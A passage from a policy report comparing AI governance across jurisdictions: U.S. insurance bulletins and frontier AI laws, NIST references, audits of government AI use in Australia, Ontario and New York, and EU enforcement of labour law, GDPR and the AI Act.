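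Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) found that adopters had made little or no material change to the text as of March 2025. Iowa added that it expected to issue more guidance on AI from outside suppliers, and Massachusetts added that it would revisit the bulletin periodically. Connecticut made the most important addition by requiring insurers based in the state to complete an AI certification every year, starting in September 2024 (Connecticut Insurance Department, *Bulletin MC-25*). InsureReinsure called the state an outlier among the early adopters for this reason.

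The 25 texts may not be fully uniform. The NAIC warns that its map doesn't certify that a state's version contains every element of the model. An NAIC representative, quoted by Hilton in April 2026, said about half of the states had adopted the model "in full or in part". A drafting note also allows states to keep their own definitions of key terms.

The shared wording also leaves a lot of room for judgement. An insurer's controls should match its own assessment of the risk to customers, and the bulletin sets no error rate or other threshold for an unacceptable system. Examiners in one state might accept a two-page policy that examiners in another would reject. American teacher evaluation laws had the same weakness.

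Twelve states agreed to test a common set of questions for examining insurers' AI between March and September 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. Eight of them had adopted the bulletin. Of the other four, California and Colorado have their own rules, and Florida and Louisiana appear on neither of the NAIC's lists. States may therefore come to examine insurers in similar ways without adopting the same text. But regulators can adapt the questions, and Hilton reports that regulators and the industry both expect the work to need more staff and training. Some departments will find this easier to pay for than others.

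### References to NIST's framework

State laws can also become similar by referring to the same outside document, usually the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups its advice to organisations under four tasks: govern (assign responsibility for AI risks), map (work out where the risks arise), measure (test for them) and manage (decide what to do about them).

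States give NIST's framework different legal effects. The insurance bulletin allows an insurer to base its programme on the framework or a similar standard. Texas's 2025 AI law offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation, for example through testing, and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. A Montana law passed the same year requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes such frameworks into account. Colorado's 2024 law also protected companies that followed NIST's framework, but the state replaced that law in May 2026.

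So a company might cite the same document in three states and get a defence against a lawsuit in one, partial proof of compliance in another and only a convenient template in the third. The shared document still gives lawyers and engineers a common vocabulary and saves each state from writing its own technical guidance. It also saves money for a state that has no AI specialists.

Referring to NIST's framework cannot make the required level of safety uniform, because the framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. Texas also refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance, whereas the insurance bulletin names version 1.0. If NIST revises the framework substantially, two states that once referred to the same advice may refer to different advice, even if neither has changed its rules.

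### Three frontier laws from one text

California, New York and Illinois have matched their laws on frontier AI more closely than any of the Australian governments have matched theirs, and they did it without a national framework. California's law came first, in September 2025. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the third on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026) and WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). (Some law firms give the date as 7 July.)

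The comparison below follows Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the safety framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
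| Published safety framework | Large developers | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

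The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Developers must explain how they would detect and reduce such risks, and publish a report before releasing a new model.

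The states copied this text from one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using "the same core regulatory template". New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law, partly by cutting the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

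Supporters of Illinois's AI law wanted it to be part of a national approach. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as part of a push for a state-led framework in place of federal regulation, and quotes Pritzker saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". If federal rules become substantially equivalent to the law's own, a state agency can let developers follow the federal ones instead. The law also keeps AI rules uniform within Illinois by stopping cities and counties from regulating AI.

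Holzinger and Knill predicted that governments would agree most on having a policy and least on its exact settings, but these laws only partly fit that prediction. The 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds are exact settings, yet all three states chose the same numbers. A state that copies a definition also copies its numbers, and no state gains much from defining a frontier model differently from its neighbours.

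The states differ more on how closely to supervise developers and how to punish them. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it in New York and Illinois, but within 15 days in California. The penalties are small everywhere relative to revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as a large developer, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue and a $3 million penalty is 0.6%. The percentages are lower for the leading developers, which earn many times as much.

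The audit is Illinois's main addition. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework that the developer wrote. ABC News describes the audit as a review of whether developers comply with their own policies. A developer with modest promises could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious ones. Race to the Top's monitoring had the same limitation.

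Few organisations could do these audits today. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Illinois has arranged to cover its own supervision costs by charging large developers fees.

Differences between these laws may matter less than differences between Australian policies, because the same few companies have to follow all three. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also satisfies California. It must also publish a summary of each Illinois audit and a redacted copy of the report on its website, where California officials can read them. Companies may therefore behave the same way everywhere by following the strictest rule. No one can test this yet, because only California's law was in force in 2026.

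### Have these texts made the states more alike?

How similar the rules are depends on how one counts the states that have adopted nothing, as Holzinger found with environmental policy. One simple measure is the share of all possible pairs of states that have the same rule. A group of n governments forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For the insurance bulletin, the 51 jurisdictions form 1,275 pairs, and the 25 adopters account for 300 of them. For the frontier laws, the 50 states form 1,225 pairs, and the three states with laws account for three.

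| | Share of pairs with the same text | Share if two states with no rule also count as alike |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance bulletin, May 2026 | 24% | 42% |
| Frontier laws, July 2026 | 0.2% | 88% |

The figures are slightly too high because they treat the adopted texts as identical. In the insurance row, the four states with their own rules count as different from every other state. In the frontier row, the 47 states with no such law make up 1,081 of the pairs.

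If two states with no law count as alike, the frontier laws have made the states less similar, because none of the 50 had such a law before California acted. On a stricter measure, which doesn't count a shared lack of law as similarity, the laws have barely begun to align the states. Another survey of legal texts would not settle which measure is better, because that depends on the reader's concern. The looser one makes sense for a company worried about conflicting requirements, since two states with no rule don't conflict, while the stricter one is more useful to someone worried about unsupervised AI.

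The cases also suggest a tradeoff between how many governments adopt a text and how much it requires of them. All nine Australian governments endorsed principles that left them free to act as they chose. About half of the American jurisdictions adopted a bulletin that explained existing law. Only three states have adopted a text that puts new legal duties on frontier developers, and two of them are home to much of the industry or its finance. Three cases can't establish a rule, but this pattern is what Downs and colleagues would expect.

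### The EU's Coordinated Plan

The European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI resembles Australia's framework more than the American templates. The European Commission and the member countries agreed on it in December 2018, and the Commission revised it in 2021. The plan mainly covers investment, research and skills, so it offers only indirect evidence about safety rules. The EU's binding AI Act is a separate law.

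The plan encouraged every member country to publish a national AI strategy by mid-2019. Two years later, 20 of the 27 had done so, according to a 2021 review by the Commission's research centre and the OECD. That is a high rate for a voluntary request, but the strategies can differ greatly in substance, since a country can meet the request with a detailed budget and timetable or with only a list of general aims.

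The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined the plan in *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024). The auditors found that the Commission's coordination with member countries had a limited effect because the Commission lacked the tools to steer them and the information to follow what they were doing. The plan aimed for about €20 billion of public and private investment in AI each year, but it didn't make clear how much each country should contribute, so no country could be held to a particular share.

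The auditors also criticised the Commission for not monitoring investment systematically and for leaving its targets unchanged since 2018. Without comparable figures, the EU couldn't make the public comparisons that the open method of coordination relied on, though these were often weak. The Commission did better with money it controlled, and generally increased EU spending on AI research.

### How ASEAN's members have diverged

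The 2024 ASEAN guide is mostly for companies that design or use AI. It recommends that they set up internal oversight, decide how much human involvement each decision needs, manage data and models carefully, and communicate with the people affected. These four areas closely follow the model framework that Singapore first published in 2019. Singapore, like New South Wales, had acted early and supplied much of the text for the other governments.

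Singapore therefore appears to follow the guide closely, although it had adopted most of the content five years earlier. It has kept its general AI frameworks voluntary and added versions for generative AI and AI agents, along with software companies can use to test their systems. It uses laws to regulate specific dangers, such as deepfakes of election candidates.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed Southeast Asia's first general AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk and puts binding duties on suppliers and users of the riskier ones. This is closer to the European approach than to the ASEAN guide.

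Other members have mostly relied on guidance so far. Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in 2023, and Malaysia published national guidelines in 2024 and then began preparing a law. Both documents contain principles much like those in ASEAN's guide, but so do most documents on AI ethics, including the OECD's 2019 principles. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the guide influenced either country.

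ASEAN's guide doesn't discourage members from going further, so Vietnam's law doesn't breach it. The guide was meant to make rules across the region easier for businesses to work with, and it may have helped member countries use similar language about risk and oversight. But a company that follows the guide in every member country will still need legal advice on Vietnam's law.

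## What do auditors find when they compare AI practice with the framework?

Auditors have found that agencies often lack a complete list of the AI they use and that many haven't adapted their contracts or testing for AI. Most auditors checked agencies against the rules of their own state or province. Only those in New South Wales and Queensland also referred to Australia's national framework, so the audits are better evidence of whether agencies follow written rules than of whether a nonbinding national agreement changes what they do.

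The most useful figures come from the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026). The Queensland Audit Office studied fewer systems in more depth, and the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers office use of AI and a large purchase. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* describes an audit by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli. Australian federal agencies have had an academic study instead of an audit. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) checked whether they had published the AI statements that federal policy requires.

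| Government | Period or date | Sample | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 2025–26 | 10 agencies with the most AI use or the most to gain from it, and 15 of their projects | State AI policy and assessment rules, plus one point from the national framework |
| Queensland | September 2025 | The department that wrote the state's AI policy, and two systems used by the transport department | State AI policy of September 2024 |
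| Ontario | January–November 2025 | The ministry in charge of AI, and one purchase of note-taking software for health workers | Provincial AI directive and other governments' strategies |
| New York State | January 2019–November 2024 | Four agencies | State AI policy, eight pages long |
| Australian federal government | February 2026 | Agencies' published AI statements | Federal standard for those statements |

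### Do governments know what AI they use?

The national framework recommends that governments keep a register of their AI. All 10 agencies in the New South Wales audit had one. Six recorded every use of AI, while the other four recorded only the systems they had assessed under the state's rules. Managers at those four agencies couldn't use the register to find systems that had skipped assessment.

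A year earlier, the same auditors had found 357 AI tools in 21 of the state's 26 largest agencies, and 15 of the 21 said they kept an inventory, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*. The change from 15 of 21 to 10 of 10 doesn't show progress, because the auditors chose the second group for its heavy or promising use of AI. Voluntary counts can miss many systems. In a separate survey of automated decision-making in New South Wales, a quarter of the 439 public bodies took part and reported 257 systems. A search of public records then found 702 more possible ones, according to iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*.

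Queensland's transport department had no inventory of its AI use. The department responsible for the state's AI policy also knew little about AI use elsewhere, because its regular survey of government computer systems didn't cover AI. But its cybersecurity unit already monitored risks across government, so the department had experience with this kind of monitoring.

New York State had no AI inventory when DiNapoli's staff examined it. The state published its first in December 2025, and only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported anything, for a total of 19 programs. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found several well-known systems missing, including the facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010. The State Police and the homeland security department both use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but only the latter listed it.

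Agencies may have made some of these omissions in good faith. They had to report AI that "directly impacts the public", and it's debatable whether that includes a tool that sorts permit applications or flags cases for investigation. Agencies could also ask to keep sensitive systems off the public list, and the state hasn't revealed how many did. Nobody checked the entries independently. The state's technology chief thought the list was "smaller than it should be".

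New York City is a rare case where auditors returned to check on progress. State Comptroller DiNapoli criticised the city's AI oversight in 2023, and by April 2026 it had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had written definitions of AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee, but it still lacked a complete inventory of AI tools and consistent citywide standards. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its latest yearly report listed a record number of tools.

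Australian federal agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires them, among other things, to disclose any AI that may significantly affect the public and describe the safeguards. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reports that 55 agencies met the deadline.

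Weatherall and her colleagues first searched for AI transparency statements as a member of the public might, then worked through official lists of agencies. They found no statement for 30 bodies that the policy might cover, although the Digital Transformation Agency considers some of these exempt. Some of the statements they found were informative, while others left out required points, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*. The researchers recommended an explicit list of the agencies that must comply, and consequences for those that don't.

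A published statement may also reveal little. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner reviewed the websites and AI statements of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. For 17 of them (74%), the public material didn't show whether they automated decisions, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Some of the 17 may not have used their authority.

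### Do agencies assess the risks?

New South Wales has the best record. Its agencies had completed the state's AI assessment for 13 of the 15 projects that auditors examined. The other two projects began before the rule existed. The state doesn't strictly require agencies to assess old systems, but its guidance tells them to apply the assessment throughout a system's life, so the auditors want the two missing assessments completed by June 2027. Four of the 15 projects also lacked a cybersecurity risk assessment.

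Revenue NSW's unlawful debt recovery came to light shortly before the state began requiring assessments. The agency wrote detailed risk assessments in 2023 and 2025, but auditors found that some had incomplete risk ratings and too little about safeguards, according to Cyber Daily. A completed form is therefore weaker evidence of practice than the figure of 13 out of 15 might suggest.

In Queensland, auditors thought the state's policy was well designed. Its risk assessment form covers all eight of Australia's national ethics principles. But agencies could use a different form, and the state didn't tell them when or how often to repeat the assessment. The auditors compared this with the national framework, which recommends reassessing the risks whenever a system moves to a new phase, such as from testing to deployment.

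Queensland's transport department hadn't completed a full ethical assessment of either system the auditors examined. One is a camera network that uses AI to spot drivers holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt, and the other is QChat, a chatbot for government staff. Both were in use before the policy took effect, so in both states every system without an assessment was older than the rule requiring one. The difference between 13 of 15 systems assessed in New South Wales and none of two in Queensland may have more to do with the systems' age than with how diligent the states are.

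Both states use AI cameras to catch people without seatbelts, which makes a closer comparison possible.

| | New South Wales | Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment under the state's AI rules | Yes, and the AI Review Committee examined it | Not in full |
| People who check a photo before a fine | At least three | Three |
| Privacy | Software crops and blurs photos | Software crops photos |
| Checks on accuracy | Regular audits | Weekly audits |

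The two programmes have much the same safeguards, though their paperwork differs widely. Both have people check the AI's results, and in Queensland these checks screen out most cases. In 2024 Queensland's AI made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million to the company that runs the cameras. The company's staff sent only 137,000, about 5%, to the state revenue office, which issued 114,000 fines. The national framework can't explain the similarity, since Queensland's programme was running before ministers agreed the framework, and New South Wales introduced its seatbelt cameras only a month after, using a process it had already built for catching phone use. Both states probably added human checks because drivers can challenge a fine in court.

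QChat was under no such external pressure. About 3,000 transport staff had used it by June 2025. The department had a dashboard showing how they used it, but nobody there was using the dashboard to look for problems. A security review in August 2024 had recommended an AI policy, staff training and a process for handling privacy breaches. A year later the department hadn't put all of these in place.

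In New York State, none of the four agencies audited had regularly reviewed its AI for accuracy or bias. The corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls without measuring its error rate, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition from AI oversight, although the state's technology office said it counted as AI. The Office for the Aging, which gave lonely older people a talking AI companion, at first told auditors it hadn't known about the state's policy.

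The Ontario auditors examined the quality of the evidence behind an assessment and found problems they would have missed if they had only checked that test results were on file. Ontario's AI directive requires testing with representative data. The ministry in charge had bought a facial recognition system that will let people prove their identity online, and the supplier had given it two test reports. One covered 214 people, a sample described in the report as too small. The other tested the system's ability to detect fakes using only people aged 18–30 and 51–70. The ministry didn't challenge either report.

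### Buying AI and using it at work

The New South Wales auditors also counted how many of the 10 agencies had taken AI's particular risks into account in their ordinary management.

| Area of management | Agencies that had considered AI |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for AI systems | 10 |
| Staff training | 8 |
| Regular reports to senior managers | 7 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| IT policies and testing | 4 |
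| Procurement | 1 |

The procurement figure comes closest to a direct test of the national framework, because the auditors took this item from the framework and noted that it isn't mandatory in New South Wales. Only one agency in 10 had acted on it, while 13 of 15 projects had the assessment that the state requires. This fits the view that officials give priority to binding rules, but it's a single item, and contracts may be harder to change than forms. The Audit Office of NSW also found that only two of the state's 10 public universities had guidance on buying AI.

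Weak procurement can let through AI systems that make serious mistakes. Ontario's purchasing agency put 20 suppliers on its approved list for AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write the notes. During selection, it tested every bidder's system on the same two simulated appointments, and medical professionals checked the notes. All 20 suppliers' systems made mistakes. Nine invented information, such as a referral nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

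The scoring system explains how they passed. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). A supplier needed 371 points to pass, and no criterion had a minimum score. A supplier that scored zero on accuracy, security and bias control would have lost 93 points and could still have scored 437.

Ontario had similar trouble controlling everyday AI use. Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 government staff visited roughly 400 AI websites. A Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them unsafe. The government had approved one chatbot, but it accounted for only 6% of staff use of popular generative AI sites. By August 2025, 1,800 of 55,000 staff, or 3%, had taken the government's voluntary course on using AI responsibly. Queensland's transport department also offered a voluntary course, and few staff attended.

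Ontario's auditors mention one case where several governments faced the same problem. In February 2025, the Canadian federal government and British Columbia blocked an AI website because of privacy and security concerns. Ontario warned its staff that month but didn't block the site until March. This delay of a few weeks is small compared with some of the differences between agencies of the same government.

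### Are the gaps wider inside governments or between them?

Agencies of the same government can differ as much as whole governments do, at least in matters they decide for themselves. Five of the 10 New South Wales agencies had their own AI policy. Queensland's treasury told auditors that it requires an ethical risk assessment before introducing any AI product, while the transport department, under the same state policy, hadn't fully assessed either of its two systems.

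Agencies in the same state can account for more of the variation in AI practice than differences between states. If an agency scores 1 for having its own AI policy and 0 for not having one, New South Wales has five agencies at each score. The variance within the state is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible for a yes-or-no measure. An imaginary state with 10 agencies and no policies would be as different from New South Wales as possible. Across the two states, the average variance within a state would be 0.125 and the variance between their averages would be 0.0625, so two-thirds of the total variation would still be between agencies in the same state.

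The result would differ for other practices. Only one of the 10 New South Wales agencies had considered AI in procurement, so the variance within the state is just 0.09. If all 10 agencies in the imaginary state had considered it, 82% of the variation would be between the two states. Governments also differ in what their central offices do. New York State had no statewide inventory, while all 10 agencies in New South Wales kept a register.

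A national comparison that gives each state a single score would miss differences between agencies. If a state has assessed half its systems, every agency may have assessed half of its own, or half the agencies may have assessed all of theirs and the rest none. In the first case, the state probably needs a stricter rule or more staff everywhere, while in the second it needs to find out what is wrong in particular agencies.

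### Why the audits can't show convergence

None of these audits measured the same practices before and after the Australian framework of June 2024, so researchers can't tell whether the states have become more alike or whether New South Wales was ahead from the start. The repeat audit of New York City shows change over time, but only in one city and under no national framework.

The auditors also used different standards. Those in New South Wales mostly checked whether an agency had a policy, register or assessment. Ontario's also examined the quality of tests and the websites that staff visited. This makes Ontario look worse than New South Wales, but nobody knows how many unsafe AI websites New South Wales officials visit. Queensland's auditors examined how well officials managed ethical risks but chose not to judge whether the two systems were ethical.

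The auditors' samples were small and far from random. An agency that uses AI heavily may have specialists that other agencies lack, or it may have bought tools faster than it could supervise them. Queensland's auditors studied only two of the state government's many systems, so their findings don't show how common problems are across the government. Auditors are also expected to look for weaknesses, and news reports tend to focus on the worst findings.

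Governments with strong, independent auditors are likely to have more staff and money than those without, so published audits probably leave out some of the weakest practice. Unaudited governments also look misleadingly good by comparison, because they have no audit findings against them.

Audits may also change the practice they examine. In 2025 the New South Wales auditors recommended that agencies adopt an AI policy and a central inventory, so some of what they found a year later may be a response to that advice. Queensland's transport department promised to assess both of its systems by the end of 2025. New South Wales replaced its AI ethics policy with a more detailed one in July 2026, after the period the auditors examined.

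### How to test the Australian framework

Whether the framework changes practice is difficult to test fairly because all nine Australian governments endorsed it at the same time, leaving no Australian state without it for comparison. Researchers could instead compare how quickly different practices spread. The framework names some good practices, such as keeping a register and planning how to switch a system off, and omits others that are about equally demanding. If the framework has an effect, the named practices should have spread faster than the omitted ones.

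1. Choose 10 practices that the framework names and 10 similar ones that it doesn't, and publish the list before collecting any data.
2. Draw a random sample of 40 AI systems from each government, with 20 launched in the two years before June 2024 and 20 in the two years after. A small territory may have to include every system it has.
3. Have two assessors score each system separately from contracts, test results and emails, without knowing which government it belongs to or, as far as possible, when it was launched.
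4. Interview staff about a smaller sample to find out whether the assessment ever changed or stopped a project.

Researchers could then use the same method as the study of Welsh and English schools, with the unnamed practices replacing England as the comparison group. The estimated effect would be how much more the named practices had spread than the unnamed ones. The method fails if the named practices were chosen because they were already spreading, so researchers should check whether both groups were spreading at the same rate before June 2024. They could also apply the checklist to Canadian provinces, which didn't endorse the framework. They should analyze New South Wales separately because it supplied much of the framework's content and was already following some of it.

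This would measure the effect on average practice. To measure convergence, researchers would compare the standard deviation of the nine governments' scores before and after, but small samples would hide some of the convergence. If about half of systems follow a practice and researchers sample 20 systems per government in each period, chance alone produces an error of about 11 percentage points in each score (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) = 0.11). If the true standard deviation between governments fell from 15 points to 10, the measured figure would fall only from about 19 to 15. Researchers can subtract the expected error, but with nine governments the result would still be rough.

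The study would cover up to 360 systems and need access to confidential files. The simplest way to get that access would be for the states' auditors-general to agree on one checklist and use it in the same year. The sample should include systems that agencies have since retired, because leaving them out could make earlier practice look better than it was.

Researchers could first try the method on a small sample of federal agencies. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) comes with a dataset of 101 published statements. Researchers could choose 20 at random and check them against the agencies' contracts and internal records to see how often a published statement matches what the agency does.

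## Do binding rules do better where capacity is uneven?

Binding rules are better than voluntary ones at getting governments to pass similar laws, but they haven't reliably evened out enforcement. Holzinger's environmental data support the first point but cover only written rules. The best evidence on practice comes from the European Union, whose members must obey the same laws but differ greatly in money, staff and administrative habits.

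### Labour law in fifteen countries

*Complying with Europe* (Falkner, Treib and colleagues, 2005) tracks six EU labour directives from the 1990s in the 15 countries that then belonged to the EU. A directive sets a binding goal that each country must write into national law by a deadline, a step called transposition. The six directives covered working time, parental leave, written terms of employment, and the protection of pregnant, young and part-time workers. For the resulting 90 cases, the team interviewed more than 180 people in ministries, interest groups and labour inspectorates.

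Fewer than a third of the cases led to a national law that was essentially correct and almost on time. To judge enforcement, the team asked whether each country could coordinate its inspectors, put enough pressure on employers who broke the rules, and tell people about their rights. France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain each had significant problems with at least one of these.

The usual theories predicted that countries would comply less when a directive required large changes or when many politicians could block it, but neither pattern held across all 15 countries. The team therefore grouped countries by how they typically behaved. *Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States* (Falkner, 2010) presents a revised grouping that includes four countries that joined the EU in 2004.

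| Group | Countries | Passing the law | Enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Denmark, Finland, Sweden | Usually prompt and correct | Good |
| Domestic politics | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, United Kingdom | Depends on parties and interest groups | Generally good |
| Transposition neglect | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal | Often no action until the Commission intervenes | Mixed |
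| Dead letters | Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia | Depends on parties and interest groups | Poor |

The four newer members, all in the "dead letters" group, passed an essentially correct law largely on time in 10 of 12 cases, a far better record than that of the older members. They had a strong incentive because they had to meet most of the requirements before they could join. Enforcement was much weaker. Labour inspectors concentrated on illegal work and workplace safety, the courts had too many cases, and many employees feared losing their jobs if they complained.

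These cases support both sides of the argument about whether governments are unable or unwilling to comply. Germany and Austria had effective administrations but resisted directives that powerful domestic groups disliked. Ireland's labour inspectorate was extremely short of resources, but the country was rich by the time of the study and could have paid for more inspectors. Its lack of capacity was therefore partly a political choice.

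The team judged enforcement mainly from interviews rather than counts of inspections and penalties. The groups are simplifications, as Falkner acknowledges. Spain belongs to a group with generally good enforcement even though it was one of the six countries with significant problems. Falkner and Treib moved Ireland and Italy into the "dead letters" group only after studying the newer members (*Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, 2007).

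### Why a missing law is easier to punish than a missing inspector

The European Commission can take a government to court for breaking EU law, and a government that ignores the ruling may have to pay a fine after a second case. According to Falkner, these proceedings typically concern governments that haven't reported a national law by the deadline, and hardly ever laws that officials fail to apply. The Commission knows when a report is missing, but it doesn't know about many violations inside countries.

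The earlier enforcement game shows why this matters. Suppose a government saves 1 by enforcing laxly, plus k if it would have to build up its capacity first, and faces a penalty of 4 if the Commission catches it. It does better by being strict when

4 × q > 1 + k,

where q is the chance of being caught. A strong government with k = 0 will be strict if q is above 25%, while a weak one with k = 2 needs q above 75%. If the Commission catches half of all violations, legal obligation makes the strong government strict and leaves the weak one lax, which widens the gap. If it catches only a tenth, neither government enforces the law. Both will still pass it, since passing a law is cheap and the Commission will certainly notice if they don't.

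Member countries still often transpose directives late. In September 2026 the Commission began proceedings against nearly all of them for missing deadlines on energy, pollution and human trafficking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The Commission sent letters about electricity markets to 18 countries, including Finland and Sweden.

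### One privacy law, very different fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) avoids the problem of late transposition because the same text has applied directly in every member country since May 2018. Differences between countries therefore come mostly from the national data protection authorities that enforce it.

Those authorities vary widely in size. Germany's federal and state authorities together employ more than a thousand people, while those of the smallest countries have a few dozen at most. Ireland's grew from fewer than 30 staff and a budget of about €2 million in 2014 to more than 200 staff and about €28 million a decade later.

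The fines vary even more. According to the Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR, they totalled about €2.8 billion in Ireland, €197 million in Italy, €131 million in France and €201,000 in Estonia. By January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper had counted about €7.1 billion in fines across Europe since 2018, of which Ireland had imposed about €4 billion. The differences mostly reflect where companies are based. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases, and Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland.

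The share of cases that end in a fine is a fairer comparison. The Austrian privacy group noyb calculated that this share averaged 1.3% between 2018 and 2023, ranging from almost 7% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands. Authorities count cases differently, and a warning may sometimes work better than a fine. Still, a lack of money is unlikely to explain why the Dutch authority fined so rarely.

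Ireland's record suggests that enforcement depended on other countries' ability to overrule an authority as well as on its budget. When national authorities disagree about a cross-border case, a board of all the authorities can make a binding decision. In 2021 Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but the fine rose to €225 million after the board intervened. In 2023 Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, but the board required one, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

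This procedure starts only once the lead authority has produced a draft decision, so it did little to speed up slow investigations. In 2025 the EU adopted a law that gives most cross-border investigations a deadline of 12 to 15 months, but it doesn't apply until 2027, nine years after the GDPR took effect.

### Who has named an AI authority?

The AI Act also depends heavily on national governments. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Market surveillance authorities investigate AI systems already on sale and can impose fines, while notifying authorities approve the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before they go on sale.

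A week before the EU deadline for naming AI oversight bodies, most governments were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). In September, Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland, which gave the job to 15 existing bodies, was one of the few countries that had declared themselves fully ready.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, keeps a tracker of these appointments. On 17 June 2026 it counted nine countries that had named both kinds of authority, 12 that had made partial progress and six that had named neither. In three of the nine (Finland, Italy and Slovenia), the national law took effect after the deadline, so at most six of the 27 countries met it in full.

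The countries that named authorities were not the ones with the best record of enforcing EU law. The table combines the tracker's count with Falkner's groups.

| Falkner's group | EU members in the group | Had named both AI authorities by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law observance | 3 | 2 |
| Domestic politics | 5 | 0 |
| Transposition neglect | 4 | 0 |
| Dead letters | 6 | 4 |
| Not in her studies | 9 | 3 |

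Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Slovenia, all from the "dead letters" group, had named both authorities while Germany and the Netherlands were still working on legislation. The four countries' record on labour law in the 1990s and 2000s is an imperfect guide to AI enforcement today, and they may have improved. But measuring enforcement by the number of named authorities would rank them above Germany, which is probably wrong.

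Official sources disagree on which countries are ready. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight countries in April 2026, and three of those were still awaiting a final national decision. Denmark wasn't on the list, although the tracker counts it among the nine because of a 2025 law. The Danish newspaper article *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reported in August that Denmark still hadn't named a national supervisor. The tracker and the article could both be right if the 2025 law didn't cover the duties on chatbots and deepfakes that began that month.

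*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) reports a later count of 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries by September 2026. This count is less useful here because the database seems to include bodies that governments had chosen but not formally appointed. It lists regulators for Austria and Belgium, where the tracker showed no appointments in June.

Governments did much better at the easier task of naming the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act. All 27 have done so, generally by listing ombudsmen, equality bodies and other organisations that already existed.

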